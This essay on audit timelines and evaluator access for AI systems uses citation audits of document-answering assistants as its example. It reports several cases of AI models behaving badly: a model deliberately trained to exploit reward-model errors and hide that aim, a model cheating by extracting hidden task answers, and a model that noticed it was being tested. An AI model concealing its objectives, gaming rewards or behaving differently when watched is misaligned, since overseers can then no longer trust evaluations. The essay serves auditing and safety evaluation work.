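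The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models suggests how long outside evaluators need. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers only the most advanced models and large-scale risks such as cyberattacks. Developers who sign it agree to give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* in places calls this a requirement, but the code's wording allows a shorter period.

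Evaluators should also get adequate access to the model, along with information such as its standing instructions, relevant training data and past test results. Developers agree not to store or analyse outside evaluators' test questions without permission, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test. The code doesn't bind a company that uses someone else's model to build and sell an assistant that answers questions about documents, but a buyer can write similar terms into a contract.

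Evaluators have often had much less than 20 business days. The table draws on miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The list is only a rough guide, because an AI model compiled it with spot checks by a person, and it omits tests of undisclosed length.

| Evaluator | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 working days |
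| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 1 week |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 8 days |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 weeks |
| METR | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 weeks |

Some models get no such test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported one case in September 2026.

According to *Expanding External Access*, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. They can run existing tests but lack the time to design new ones, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed. Two evaluators of Claude Opus 4.6 handled short deadlines differently, and Anthropic published both their statements. The UK AI Security Institute used its three days to run an existing set of tasks that checked whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage "on our task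 suite", but said it had tried a limited number of scenarios and could have missed very rare behaviour.

Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. It found no serious misbehaviour, but the model's output often mentioned that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. It wrote that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developers intend. A citation auditor who runs out of time can likewise write that the audit should not count as evidence either way.

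A deadline can also arrive before evaluators have settled how to score the results. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's software skills depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting a task's hidden answers. More runs of the same test would not have settled how to score those attempts. An auditor who discovers such a problem on the last day should report the result under each scoring rule.

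### A hidden objective and four teams

Extra time does little to help an evaluator who can't see the evidence. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which access to evidence made a large difference.

One group of researchers gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret fault. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers in place of people. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Haiku about these errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited the other five, a sign that it had learned to seek high scores in general. The researchers then trained it never to admit that it was seeking high scores.

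Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After some open-ended investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to identify the reward-model errors as the cause and produce the full list of 52.

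The teams chatted with the model and asked it to rate its own character. They also wrote the beginning of its answers as private notes to see what it would reveal. Some used a sparse autoencoder to look for suspicious features in its internal activity. Three teams succeeded by finding the small set of training documents that described the errors. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model to recite it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

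One researcher on the best team found the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features became active, and found one that led to the documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data by meaning, with the same prompt, worked equally well. The quick success therefore seems to have depended more on having the data than on looking inside the network.

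The features were more useful when the search began from a symptom. Searching the training data for an omelette recipe with chocolate in it turned up only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

Only one team lacked the data, so differences in skill or in access to the model could explain part of the result. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions and notes that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault. Anthropic's summary reports working time only for the best team, so it doesn't show how much an extra day would have helped the others.

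In a document-answering product, the document store and the logs of retrieved passages are the closest equivalents of the training data. If an assistant quotes an old refund policy, an auditor who can search the store may find the outdated file in minutes, while one with only the chat window could spend a week proving the answer wrong without learning why.

### What more time can't replace

Access and time partly make up for each other. *Expanding External Access* points out that an evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities needs fewer samples for a precise result. But when the deadline is close, evaluators may not have time to read the extra information. More staff can label citations faster, but some steps have to happen in sequence. For example, if a pilot exposes a flaw in the labelling rule, evaluators have to fix the rule before they label the main sample.

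More time doesn't make up for missing access, as a dispute in late 2026 illustrates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a final version shortly before release was insufficient, and called for outside evaluators with the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but objected that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot and that the limits might prevent a definite finding, even though four months is far longer than the code's 20 business days.

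### A product that changes during the test

ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) warns buyers that AI and other automated systems can change in real time, which complicates oversight. If a vendor updates a model during a test, the average error rate may not be accurate for either version. Suppose a buyer checks 200 citations in the first week of a test and finds 10 unsupported (5%). The vendor then updates the model, and 30 of the next 200 are unsupported (15%). The combined rate of 10% is too high for the first version and too low for the second.

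The simplest protection is a frozen version of the model that the vendor keeps available until the test ends. If the vendor releases a different version to customers in the meantime, the auditor should repeat part of the test on it. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

If the vendor can't freeze the product, the auditor should ask for a dated log of every change to the model, the standing instructions and the search settings. The auditor should also put the questions in random order. If reviewers test easy questions in the first week and hard ones in the second, nobody can tell whether an update or the harder questions caused a rise in errors.

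An auditor can detect some unannounced updates by asking the same 20 questions every morning and comparing the retrieved passages. The passages are a better signal than the answers, whose wording may vary without any update. An unchanged search system will usually return the same passages for the same question, so a sudden change on many questions suggests that someone has altered the documents or the search. An update to the model alone might not change the passages, so the auditor should also record the model version if the product reports it. These 20 questions should stay separate from the main sample, because a vendor who notices them could fix those answers specifically.

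### A professional with 15 minutes

A lawyer or doctor who checks one answer needs to know whether that answer is safe to use, not to estimate an error rate. A low error rate per citation gives her limited comfort if the answer has many citations.

A random check is also a poor use of her time. If one of 12 citations is bad, checking three at random finds it only a quarter of the time. She should start with the statements she will act on, such as a dose, a filing deadline or the rule that decides the case. For each, she should open the source, find the passage and read far enough to see whether the source later rejects the point. If she can't check a statement that matters, she should leave it out or find the answer another way. One invented or badly misused source is a reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

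Guan measured 31 seconds per claim for news. At that rate, checking 20 claims would take about ten minutes. Harder material takes several times as long.

Vendors often answer concerns about errors by saying that a professional reviews every output. An auditor can test whether staff have time to do this. If a doctor receives 20 summaries in a shift and each takes 10 minutes to check against the record, checking them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the schedule allows only 30 minutes, the doctor can fully check just three of them.

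### Do AI helpers buy time?

AI can help auditors write test questions, spot failures and draft reports. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for failures in AI shopping assistants, both with and without AI helpers. With the helpers, the average share of attempts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of approaches. But the helpers' suggestions sometimes narrowed what people tried next.

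The participants often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. The real saving is therefore smaller than it appears, because a quick approval doesn't replace a careful label. An auditor can reduce the problem by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Helpers that search for failures are good at finding examples, but the 14.2% isn't the failure rate customers would see, because the participants were trying to make the assistants fail.

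Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who work on responsible AI in industry. The interviewees wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could reproduce each failure after a fix. They also regarded the AI helpers as systems that somebody has to test and maintain.

Some AI agents can carry out much of an investigation themselves. Anthropic tested three kinds in 2025. One, an investigator agent, attempted the hidden-objective exercise that three of the four human teams had solved, and it succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fix on an early theory, so the researchers added software that ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this exercise while developing the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar problem.

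Running more agents takes little human time, but somebody has to recognise the right answer. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, ten runs would have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct explanation, but they would probably also produce several wrong ones.

A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. These are 2025 results, and agents built on newer models may do better. An auditor who wants to rely on such an agent should first try it on a copy of the model with known faults.

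### One day, one week and one month

The schedules below are for two reviewers who each work seven hours a day and need five minutes per citation. The hours not listed are for preparation, settling disagreements and writing.

| Time available | Order of work | Claims left untested |
|---|---|---|
| One day (14 hours) | Restate the claim and read the vendor's evidence (3 hours). Have both reviewers label 60 citations (10 hours). Remove the only source of a few facts and ask again (1 hour). | Error rates well below 5%; the accuracy of explanations; how often the system uses its sources |
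| One week (70 hours) | Label 300 citations, 60 of them twice (30 hours). Change 50 facts in a test copy of the documents (10 hours). Test explanations with one hint and several changed facts (12 hours). | Error rates well below 1%; rare but serious errors; other influences on the answers; whether staff notice mistakes |
| One month (280 hours) | Label 1,000 citations, 200 of them twice, with extra checks on statements that could do harm (100 hours). Test source use and explanations on several kinds of question (70 hours). Measure whether staff notice errors (40 hours). Repeat a sample after an update (15 hours). | Error rates well below 0.3%; influences nobody thought to test; later versions |

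If the vendor claims to have found a mechanism inside the model, the one-month audit should include a comparison with null models. The vendor can run this comparison while the reviewers label citations.

The auditor should ask for logs and documents before the schedule starts. Verma and colleagues note that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and that logging can be inadequate, so the records may take days to arrive or may not exist. When reading the vendor's evidence, the auditor can ask four questions from Corporate Compliance Insights: what the test was meant to find out, why the vendor chose those measurements, what assumptions or limits affected the results, and what the vendor didn't test.

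A one-day audit is more likely to refute a claim than to confirm it. If 12 of 60 sampled citations are unsupported, the 95% confidence interval for the unsupported share is about 12% to 32%, which refutes a promise that at most 5% are unsupported. If none of the 60 are unsupported, the upper limit is about 5%, which barely meets the promise. Removing a document to test the system is also worth an hour, because a single confirmed exception disproves the claim that answers come "only from your documents".

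The order should change if the buyer depends on a different claim. A lender that must explain its refusals should spend most of a one-week audit on tests that change facts in applications, even if that leaves time to check only 60 citations.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long used levels of assurance to show how much work supports a conclusion. ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims other than past financial statements, has two. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states that the claim is correct, for example "In our opinion, the vendor has measured its citation error rate correctly." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the claim is wrong.

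Neither reasonable nor limited assurance corresponds to a percentage, so a 95% confidence interval does not by itself provide reasonable assurance. An auditor who promised reasonable assurance can't switch to limited assurance just because there isn't enough evidence. Under the standard, the auditor has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. Apollo's statement on Claude Opus 4.6 resembles declining to give a conclusion, although Apollo was not working under this standard.

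The phrase "nothing came to our attention" can mislead a reader who doesn't know how hard the auditor looked. A system with a 1% error rate has a 55% chance of passing 60 checks without an error. A shortened audit should therefore state its time, access, sample and omissions beside the result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* puts its four-week assessment window and a statement about redactions at the top. With invented details, the finding from a one-day audit might read:

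We had one working day, 3 March, with access to the assistant, its documents and its February question log. Two reviewers checked 60 citations, each from a different randomly chosen answer. Four were unsupported (6.7%, 95% interval 2.6% to 15.9%), which neither confirms nor refutes the vendor's claim that at most 5% are. We did not measure how often the assistant uses the sources it cites or test its explanations. The result applies to version 4.2 with the documents and settings in use on 3 March.

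If the vendor had the right to approve the text, the finding should disclose that too. METR disclosed in its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the summary.

### When a finding expires

Under the EU code, developers should update their risk reports when something materially undermines the reports' conclusions. Examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident and evidence that the original tests were flawed. If a developer deliberately makes a change that calls for an update, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, a developer also has to update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

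The same approach works for citations and explanations, although different changes affect different findings.

| Change | Findings that no longer hold | Findings that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | All findings about the system's behaviour | The labelling rules and test questions |
| New standing instructions | Citation rates, source use and explanations, unless a retest shows little change | Findings about the model's internal mechanism, if they held under varied instructions |
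| New search settings, or documents of a new kind | Citation rates and source use | Tests of explanations for decisions that use no retrieved documents |
| New automated judge or threshold | The judge's catch rate and false-flag rate, and any rate corrected with them | Rates based on human labels |
| New users or subjects | The average rate across all questions | Rates for the kinds of question already tested |

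The retrieval index, the searchable copy of the documents, is the hardest case because a company may add files every day. If every new file invalidated the audit's findings, they could expire within a day. The contract can distinguish routine additions from changes such as a new language, a new type of document or a different passage length. Even a routine addition can matter if it contradicts an older file, so the auditor should retest questions about any policy that has changed.

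Repeating the one-day audit is a reasonable minimum after a larger change. A sample of 60 would probably reveal a jump in the unsupported rate from 5% to 20%, but would usually miss a rise from 5% to 7%. The finding should also expire, perhaps six months after the test, because the underlying model's supplier may update the model without telling the vendor.
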